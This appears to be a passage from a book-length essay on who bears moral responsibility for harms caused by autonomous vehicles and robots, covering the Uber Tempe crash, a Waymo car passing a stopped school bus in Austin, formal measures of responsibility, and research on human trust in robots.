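On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows her looking down until just before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television show, though Elish notes that she may have been looking at the screen for monitoring the car. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver might face charges.

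The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found serious failings at Uber. Its preliminary report said the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The final report, in November 2019, added that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and did little to check whether that person was paying attention.

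The board gave the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors had decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, becoming the only person convicted over the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

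Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. Bainbridge's work explains why a safety driver's mind wanders, but that doesn't excuse watching a show. Still, Uber had created a job in which lapses were predictable, then removed the second person and the automatic brake that could have made up for them. She deserved some of the blame, but the criminal law unfairly placed all of it on her.

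Carmakers can also assign responsibility to the driver before any crash happens. Elon Musk said in 2015 that drivers using Tesla's Autosteer remained responsible, although a jury in 2025 found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

### A school bus in Austin

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, so there is no safety driver to distract. But its cars can ask a remote assistant for help. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice that doesn't yet name a cause, investigators describe what happened after one car did so in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026:

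1. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The stopped Waymo sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road.
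6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped in this situation, so six vehicles broke it, five of them with human drivers.

Texas officials had already counted at least 19 earlier cases that school year when Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Neither this update nor an earlier one stopped the violations. The district had documented 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), and federal regulators were still asking in November 2026 whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school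 bus stop signs*).

Tracking failed on 12 January. The relevant reason to wait was that children might cross, and the law makes that reason binding. The car responded to it at first, which the Linyi robot could not do. But Nozick's test applies to the whole system, including the assistant, and that system drove on while the bus was still loading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require enough reliability for the purpose, so a single failure wouldn't prove the cars were outside human control, but two dozen failures of the same kind, some after two attempted fixes, are much better evidence.

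Tracing is harder to judge. The assistant knew what "No" meant as an answer but may not have known what the car would do with it. The engineers knew what the car would do, but may have relied on the assistant to catch its mistakes. If so, the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belonged to different people, as in the hospital. Tracing probably held for Waymo's managers, who had received months of complaints by January and so were in a position to understand both the fault and the blame it would bring.

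### The question, the view and the car's own evidence

The prompt combined two questions. A "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active, and an assistant who couldn't see the signals might also have chosen it. The prompt also didn't mention that the car might drive on after a "No". A child could have died if that answer was wrong, while a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the empty car by perhaps a minute. A better design would ask separately about the lights and the stop arms, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and keep the car waiting unless the assistant could confirm that neither was active.

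The NTSB's notice doesn't describe what the assistant could see. A slow connection seems unlikely to have made the images out of date, though *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises that possibility. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The passing cars could have blocked the view, or the picture could have been too small or too dark. The mistake was careless if the assistant had a clear view of flashing lights and answered "No" anyway. But if the screen showed a bus half hidden behind another car, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen and allowed a confident answer.

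The companies usually say that the car makes the final decision. Markey had written to seven of them, and they all replied, including Waymo and the driverless truck maker Aurora (2026), that their vehicles can ignore bad advice. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this.

The assurance is more plausible for some kinds of help than for others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and the car can wait. In Austin, however, the assistant supplied a fact that the car had requested, presumably because its software could not determine it reliably. A car that needs help for this reason is also less able to check the answer it receives.

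Even so, an uncertain car has some evidence of its own. Suppose its sensors put the chance that the bus was loading at 70%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus was loading would still be

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

These figures are only an illustration, but a one-in-nine chance of driving past children at a bus stop is far too high. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the Senate that human guidance is "just one additional input", according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). If the software works that way, its engineers either gave the assistant's answer too much weight or set the acceptable risk too high.

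### What the company owed

Waymo had other options besides a better prompt. In November 2025 the school district had asked it to stop operating during school bus hours, and it had refused. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. He asks how a company should decide when to stop operating if it has proof that its cars keep breaking a safety rule.

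In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of these incidents led to a collision, and that it is confident its cars do better than human drivers. Koopman roughly calculates that they do perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim is conclusive, but the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. The law exists for the rare occasion when a child steps out, and two dozen violations are too few to show how often a child would be hit.

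Waymo's overall safety record is a better argument. Over 127 million miles, it reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If it had withdrawn its cars every school morning, some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. That is a reason not to ground the whole fleet, but it doesn't explain why the cars couldn't avoid streets with stopped buses until the fix worked. Waymo knew about a specific danger to children and could have reduced it with little disruption to its service, so it deserves more of the blame for 12 January than the assistant does.

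The assistant could still become a moral crumple zone. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it judges assistants on correctness and handling time, and that a mistake leads to "instant decertification" until the worker completes more training. Removing someone who keeps making errors is reasonable, but if the prompt was ambiguous, retraining one worker does not fix it for the next one. Aurora's letter describes a better practice, in which the company investigates why an error happened and may change its tools.

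### Assistants or drivers?

Koopman argues that calling remote staff "assistants" shields them and their employer from a driver's duties. A human driver who passed a loading school bus would face a penalty. The Michigan worker's answer had much the same effect, but an assistant by definition only gives information, so the software counts as the driver, and it has no licence to lose. In his post on the Austin cases, Koopman writes that a human with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators had taken no discernible action against Waymo. He suggests something like penalty points for driverless fleets, which would force a company to stop or restrict its cars after repeated violations.

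Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a related wrong called "agency laundering", in which people obscure who is responsible for the results of a decision by inserting technology into it. A robotaxi company could attribute a bad decision to the software when someone asks about the staff, or to a worker's error when someone asks about the software.

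The companies reply that "assistant" is an accurate description. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars or steer them. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool. About 70 are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43, so they can't be driving them all. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that Waymo's practices match an industry standard for remote assistance, which excludes driving.

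This reply works for the workers, because somebody who sees a street for a few seconds can't carry out a driver's duty to keep watching the road. If the law gave assistants that duty, it would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish warns about. But the reply doesn't help the employer. If no human is driving, the company that built and runs the driving system is the obvious party to take on a driver's duties. The assistant should have the narrower duty to answer carefully and to say when the picture isn't good enough.

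Remote staff with similar job titles can also have very different powers. At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, assistants can approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour but can't control the vehicle. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less, and then drive it at up to 10. While they control the car, they are teleoperators rather than assistants and should have a driver's duties. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

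Remote staff have also taken over some of a driver's tasks. When a Waymo car hit a girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A human driver would have had to do much the same.

It is hard to know how much the cars depend on such help, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number would mislead, since the car usually resolves the problem before anyone answers its request. Waymo could instead publish the share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did, which would be much more informative. No federal standard covers the remote staff's work or sets an acceptable delay. The companies' average one-way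 delays run from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and research suggests that 300 is enough to make remote driving dangerous.

### A teleoperator in the home

Some home robots rely on remote staff much more heavily. According to a product liability litigator writing on Mondaq, 1X's humanoid robot NEO does about 60–70% of its work autonomously, and a teleoperator in California wearing a virtual reality headset does the rest. The teleoperator can see into the buyer's home.

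Suppose such a robot drops a pan of hot water near a toddler. If the teleoperator was moving the arm, she controlled it directly, unlike the assistant in Michigan, so calling her an assistant would be plainly wrong. She owes the child at least the care that a visitor carrying the pan would owe. But she may not know that there is a toddler in the house, and the headset may not show the floor behind the robot. The parents know about the child but may not know whether a person or a policy is moving the arm. Only the company can tell each of them what the other knows, so it should warn the parents when a human takes over and tell the teleoperator who else is in the room.

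People can also mistake a teleoperator's work for the machine's. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a conference where a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug, it embraced him, and the audience applauded the robot. An operator just out of the audience's view was controlling every movement. A buyer who had seen that performance might leave a child alone with the robot. If it then hurt the child while running on its own, the people who hid the operator would share the blame.

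## Calculating each party's share of responsibility

Waymo deserves more of the blame for the Austin school bus incident than the assistant who answered "No", but it is hard to say how much more. Several computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas for calculating each party's share of responsibility. Most measure causal responsibility, though one is also meant to measure blame.

### Counting the changes

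The simplest test for a cause asks whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, but the votes together clearly caused the win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how much else would have to change before a particular vote mattered. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

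dr = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on what that party did. A party that was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1.

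Suppose a hospital's delivery robot fails to detect a patient, and the supervisor watching it fails to press the stop button. Either of them could have prevented the collision, so k is 0 for both and each scores 1. Now suppose a care home's lifting robot must lock its wheels while its supervisor fastens the sling, and both fail. Either failure alone would have made the resident fall. Correcting one would have helped only if the other were corrected too, so k is 1 for both and each scores 1/2.

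These scores need not add up to 1, so they are not percentages. They total 2 in the hospital, 1 in the care home and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. A score of 1 means that a party's behaviour was decisive, and several parties can be decisive at once. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

Oddly, a party's score falls when other parties also fail. The supervisor who forgot the sling scores 1/2 because the robot also failed to lock its wheels. If the robot had locked them, she would have scored 1, although she would have been just as careless. This makes the formula a poor guide to blame, but engineers can still use it to look for missing backups, because a component scores 1 when a safe outcome depends on it alone.

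The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores 1 or 1/2 depending on whether the analyst may consider a case in which Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. An investigator would face the same choice if the sling had opened a second before the wheels rolled. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that also considers what is normal, which affects what people call a cause.

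Chockler and Halpern suggest giving larger contributions more weight. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which seems to be a slip. The porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so their definition gives each person 1, and adding weights doesn't change that.

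They also mention work on a version that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join. Shapley shares always add up to the whole. But each party's share is one half in both the hospital and the care home, so the shares don't distinguish a harm that needed two failures from one that needed only one.

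### What the person believed

Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting:

db = Σ Pr(s) · dr(s)

Here s is a possible situation, Pr(s) is the probability the person gave it, dr(s) is the degree of responsibility their action would have in it, and Σ means adding up the results for all situations. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

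Suppose the hospital supervisor doesn't press the button because she thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will stop by itself. If it does, nobody gets hurt and her score is 0. If it doesn't, the collision depends on her and her score is 1. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But if she had read that morning's fault report, she would have put the chance of failure at 80%, and her degree of blame would be 0.8.

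Chockler and Halpern accept that what a person should have known may matter more than what they did know, especially in court. So before calculating the supervisor's blame, someone has to decide whether her job included reading fault reports. Judging her only on what she believed would reward overconfidence, because she would get a blame score of 0 if she were certain that the robot couldn't fail.

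Even the figure of 0.1 is misleading. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so ignoring a one-in-ten chance that a robot will run into a patient is very careless. The formula does not account for this because Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

### How much the person adds to the machine

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that a designer needs an average over many future events, not a score for one past event. Their measure is

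Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and machine together carry out, such as stopping or going. It is not the harm that may follow. Y stands for everything on the machine's side, including its sensor readings, its analysis and the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of action z. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's part. A score of 0 means that the machine's part completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means that it tells us nothing about the action.

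Suppose a robot says "stop" and "go" equally often, and its supervisor reverses it 5% of the time, in a way that nothing in the robot predicts. Stopping and going are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

so the supervisor's score is about 0.29. Other rates of reversal give these scores:

| How often the supervisor reverses the robot | Score |
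|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 20% of the time | 0.72 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The formula measures how unpredictable the action remains once we know what the robot recommended. It counts all of that unpredictability as the person's contribution, whether it comes from knowledge or carelessness, so the score does not depend on whether the reversals were sensible. A supervisor who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score. One who always does the opposite of what the robot recommends gets 0, although she changes every action, because her choice can be predicted from the recommendation.

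Douer and Meyer rule out the coin-tosser in their main application, a weapon system, by assuming a rational operator who has her own information and knows how good the machine is. In that model, if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, her score falls below 0.2, even though she has the final say. If it is more than three times as good, her score is close to 0. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and may expose that person to unjustified blame. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports experiments in which the model, adjusted for some systematic biases, helped to predict both how people behaved and how responsible they felt.

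This is a good warning to designers, but a low score doesn't excuse a particular supervisor. The measure describes what people usually contribute, which can be much less than they could have contributed. A safety driver who watches a show and never touches the brake scores 0, because the car determines every action, but the driver in Tempe could probably have prevented the death by paying attention.

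### Judging a single decision

Entropy needs a record of many decisions, so it can't be used for a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures. The first is the person's share of the information behind a decision:

share = D(b, m) / (D(b, m) + D(b, h))

Here b is the set of probabilities a rational person would reach using all the information available, m is what she would reach from the machine's information alone, and h is what she would reach from her own observations alone. D is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and is 0 when they are identical. The second measure is how reasonable her action was:

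reasonableness = e^U(a) / e^U(a*)

where U(a) is the expected value of the action she took, U(a*) is the expected value of the best action available, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718….

In one example, a detection system reports a signal. The chance that the signal is real is 72% based on the system alone, 1% based on the operator's own observation alone, and 8% based on both. She rejects the report, and the signal turns out to be real. Her share of the information is about 79%, but her decision scores 1 for reasonableness, because rejecting the report was the best choice given what she knew.

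This formula is more useful after an accident than the others, because it distinguishes contributing to the accident from deciding badly. But its score depends on the units used to measure value. If two options are worth 1 and 2, choosing the worse one scores about 0.37. In units a tenth the size, the options are worth 10 and 20, and the same choice scores almost 0. An investigator would also need to know what the person could see, and in the Austin case it is unclear what the assistant could see.

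### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

Another group of researchers asks whether anyone is responsible at all under a given procedure. They count a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. This adapts the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated and rejected in 1969.

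Suppose a rescue robot starts only if two operators press their buttons at the same moment. If it starts and crushes someone, both operators are responsible, because either could have prevented it. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call this diffusion of responsibility. If neither presses and a trapped person dies, there is a responsibility gap: nobody is responsible, because neither operator could have guaranteed that the robot would start. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the rule that two American officers must turn their keys together to launch a missile.

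They prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows all the earlier moves has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one party can guarantee either answer. That party need not use the power. For example, a dean who could decide a question alone but passes it to a committee is responsible for whatever the committee decides. Likewise, a company that could decide whether its robots run but leaves this to a vote of its site managers remains responsible for the result.

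The theorem doesn't require the dictator to be human. If the robot makes the final choice, the procedure formally has no responsibility gap, but the only responsible party may be a machine that nobody can sensibly blame. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that a machine's responsibility should for now pass to its owners and manufacturers. That seems sensible, but it is a moral and legal judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

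Avoiding diffusion, where more than one party is responsible for the same outcome, can also require concentrating power. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider parties that act in turn and know what the others have done. With two parties, diffusion can be ruled out only if one of them controls the whole decision. With more, the procedure has to be an elected dictatorship, in which the parties choose one of them to decide alone. The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote on paper ballots, where voters don't know how the others voted. Such a vote avoids diffusion, but only because no single voter can prevent the result, which leaves a gap where nobody is responsible. Diffusion isn't always worth avoiding. It is safer to have two people who can each stop a dangerous robot than to have one, even if they later blame each other.

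Making people act in a fixed order can close some gaps. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must send a woman and a man in matching colours. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately, nobody matches and the judges disqualify them. None of the three could have guaranteed a match. If the men choose first and Ann last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. But a fixed order still leaves a gap in the rescue robot example. If the first operator refuses to press, the second can do nothing, and the first could not have guaranteed a start.

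Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, deal with the remaining cases by asking who is responsible for the gap itself. If nobody reviews a paper because the head of a conference committee never assigned a reviewer, the head is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that when each party acts once, in turn, somebody is always responsible either for the harm or for a gap in responsibility, provided the harm was avoidable at the start. This is because somebody must have made the move that made the harm unavoidable. At a robot show with no supervisor, that could be the manager who failed to appoint one.

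Whether there is a responsibility gap can also depend on the definition of responsibility. The robot and supervisor in the care home each score 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. But neither alone could have guaranteed the resident's safety, so neither is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition, which leaves a gap. The supervisor was still careless to forget the sling, whichever definition is used.

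### A theorem about people and autonomous machines

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that sufficiently autonomous systems make it impossible to divide responsibility properly. They require any division to meet four conditions:

1. A party gets a share only if its action affected the chance of the outcome.
2. No party's share is larger than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
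3. At least one party's share reaches some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and machines respond to one another. For each machine in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two fractions: how far it acts on its own policy instead of one its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. They call the smallest of these products Λ̂. If n is the number of parties in the smallest loop, the four conditions supposedly can't all hold when

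Λ̂ > 1 − 1/n

The argument is that nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ̂. For example, suppose the loop consists of a robot, a planning program and a supervisor, and Λ̂ is 0.7. Each can have a share of at most 0.3, which adds up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The proof assumes that each machine's behaviour is a mixture of a human-approved policy and its own, that parties can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it, and that the feedback settles into a single stable state. These assumptions are restrictive, but two other problems are more serious.

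The first is that the conditions can contradict each other even without any AI. Suppose a man working a crane by hand swings a load over a pavement, knowing there is a 1% chance it will hit someone, and it does. If he is the only party, condition 2 limits his share to 1%, while condition 4 requires it to be 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a proper division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes the parties' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is usually false for rare accidents.

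The second problem is the inference from independence to foresight. A formula in the paper's appendix includes how often an outcome happens anyway, but the main argument leaves out this frequency. If a group of robots blocks a fire exit nine nights out of ten, everyone can foresee this with 90% confidence, even if they know nothing about how the robots decide.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so this result shows little more than that the program worked. They acknowledge that these tests don't show whether the model fits real systems.

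The theorem's second condition wrongly equates how likely a harm was with how much responsibility someone has for it. Someone who exposes a stranger to a 1% risk of death for no good reason can be fully to blame if the stranger dies. The theorem therefore doesn't show that autonomy makes responsibility impossible to assign.

### Duties, foresight and fairness

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a responsibility score of 1 to both the boy who crossed the cordon in Linyi and whoever started the robot. It does not account for the staff's duty to keep the audience safe or for the boy's age.

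Their measure of blame includes foresight, but only as a probability that somebody has to supply. For the rental firm, that could be the probability it assigned before the show or the one it would have assigned after testing the stop button in a rehearsal. The formula doesn't specify which to use.

The formulas also don't determine what division would be fair. In the stop-or-go example, the supervisor's score of 0.29 leaves 0.71 with the machine, which can't apologise or pay. Somebody still has to divide that part among the developer, the manufacturer and the deployer, who may differ greatly in how much they earned from the robot and what it would have cost them to make it safer. These formulas can't replace the judgements of this kind that a jury has to make when it assigns percentages of fault.

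## Trust in robots: when it is well placed and when it is excessive

A user's share of the blame often depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the robot. A parent who leaves a toddler alone with a humanoid robot may have been careless, or may have believed what the seller told her. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people come to trust machines, and their findings help tell these two cases apart.

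### Trusting someone and relying on something

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Trusting someone means counting on their good will, so trust can be betrayed. A friend who promised to wake you for a flight and couldn't be bothered has betrayed you in a way that a broken alarm clock can't. People can also be merely relied on. Immanuel Kant walked so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed, because he didn't walk for their benefit.

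On this account, nobody can trust today's robots in the full sense, because a robot has no good will to count on. But the people behind it can have good will or lack it. Suppose a company advertises that its care robot never misses a fall, knowing that it misses one in ten. When the robot fails to report a fall, the family has good reason to feel betrayed by the company. If the robot instead fails because of a weak part that nobody could have known about, the family has been disappointed but not betrayed.

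Someone buying a vacuum cleaner often counts only on the company's fear of lawsuits, not on its good will. A family who let a company's robot look after a grandmother are more likely to count on the company's good will as well, especially if the company told them how much it cares about her.

Engineers use the word "trust" more loosely. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine, since the definition doesn't require good will. The experiments described below mostly concern trust in this sense.

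Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. A nurse may trust a delivery robot but carry the medicine herself because setting up the robot takes too long. She may also distrust the robot but use it because she is too busy to go herself. So the fact that people follow a robot doesn't prove that they trust it.

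### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A care worker might trust a lifting robot because it has lifted residents safely for months, because she understands how it detects a loose sling, or because the maker designed it for frail people.

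Trust that has only one of these bases tends to be fragile. If the care worker knows only that the robot has never dropped anyone, a single fall could destroy her trust. If she also knows how it detects a loose sling, she may see that the fall had an unusual cause. She may also notice that the method won't work with a new type of sling, even though the robot's record is perfect.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

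People can also judge a machine accurately overall but misjudge how well it handles a particular task. Lee and See call trust "specific" when it distinguishes between a machine's functions and changes with the situation. The hospital delivery robot in the earlier example copes well with people but can't detect glass doors. A nurse who trusts it equally with both could have about the right amount of trust on average and still send it into a glass door.

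Even someone whose trust in a machine is calibrated has to consider the stakes and the alternatives when deciding whether to rely on it. A robot that finds the right resident 98% of the time is good enough to deliver newspapers but not to hand out heart medicine, unless the staff who would otherwise do it make mistakes more often.

### First impressions

People often have to decide whether to trust a robot before they have seen it do anything. Serena Booth, then a student at Harvard, had a knee-high robot ask people to let it into a student residence. ISPR's *Study*, a post from the International Society for Presence Research, reports that when she disguised it as a courier delivering cookies for an invented start-up, people let it in 76% of the time. Only one of the 108 participants in the whole experiment asked whether the robot had card access. In later interviews, people who had felt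 threatened by the robot were just as likely to have let it in. One participant admitted letting it in to get a picture for Snapchat. So some of the 76% probably reflects curiosity or politeness more than trust.

People inferred the robot's supposed purpose from the cookies. They had no information about how well it performed or how it worked, and Booth could suggest a false purpose with a box and a company name.

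People often respond to machines socially, but the evidence is mixed on whether a humanlike appearance has a similar effect. A pooled analysis of 20 studies found tentative signs that more humanlike features made children trust a robot's competence less. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of research on adults, found that trust depended most on the robot, particularly its performance, and somewhat on the surroundings. It found little evidence that the user's characteristics mattered.

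People who trust automation are not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. The researchers had expected the opposite. This is only one result, but it is a reason not to assume after an accident that a trusting user must have been inattentive.

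### The staged fire

If performance matters so much, people should stop following a robot they have just seen fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this prediction in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the best-known experiment on the subject. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. In some runs the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. In others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

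Once the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. Robinette said in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that all of them followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some obeyed when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

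The result surprised the researchers because people in earlier simulations had trusted a robot significantly less after a single failure in a navigation task (Robinette and Wagner, 2015, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) proposes that people in danger may also shift responsibility for the decision onto the robot, much as bystanders leave it to one another to act.

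Following the robot may have been more sensible than it looks. The hallway was full of smoke, and the robot was pointing to another way out. Someone who thought the back exit had a 60% chance of being safe and the smoky route 50% should have followed the robot, even though 60% is poor for a safety device. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, and could reasonably assume that the university wouldn't let a robot lead them into a fire. They would then have been trusting the researchers, one of whom was in fact steering the robot from a hidden position. The dark room is stronger evidence of overtrust, because the volunteers could see that the furniture was in the way.

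### Later evacuation studies

Alan Wagner, one of the 2016 researchers, also worked on a larger test, reported in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023). The researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people who weren't expecting it. A robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. This confirms that people tend to follow robots in a staged emergency, but the experiment did not test the more surprising 2016 finding that people followed a robot they had already seen fail.

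An online experiment did include earlier failures. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual building in which a robot led each participant to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. When the emergency began, some participants also saw a crowd running the other way. In one version a single robot led the person all the way out, and in the other, robots stood at the junctions and pointed towards the next robot. The percentages of people who followed were:

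| What the participant had seen | One robot led the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

These people were selective about when they followed. With one robot leading, a mistake reduced the number who followed, a crowd reduced it more, and both together nearly eliminated it. But Wagner reports mixed results when his laboratory used physical experiments to check its simulations, and people at a computer don't feel the fear they would in a real fire. He therefore argues that simulations need support from tests with real robots. Still, based on these figures, one precaution for real buildings would be to give people a second source of information, such as a lit exit sign that the robot doesn't control.

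### Orange juice in a plant pot

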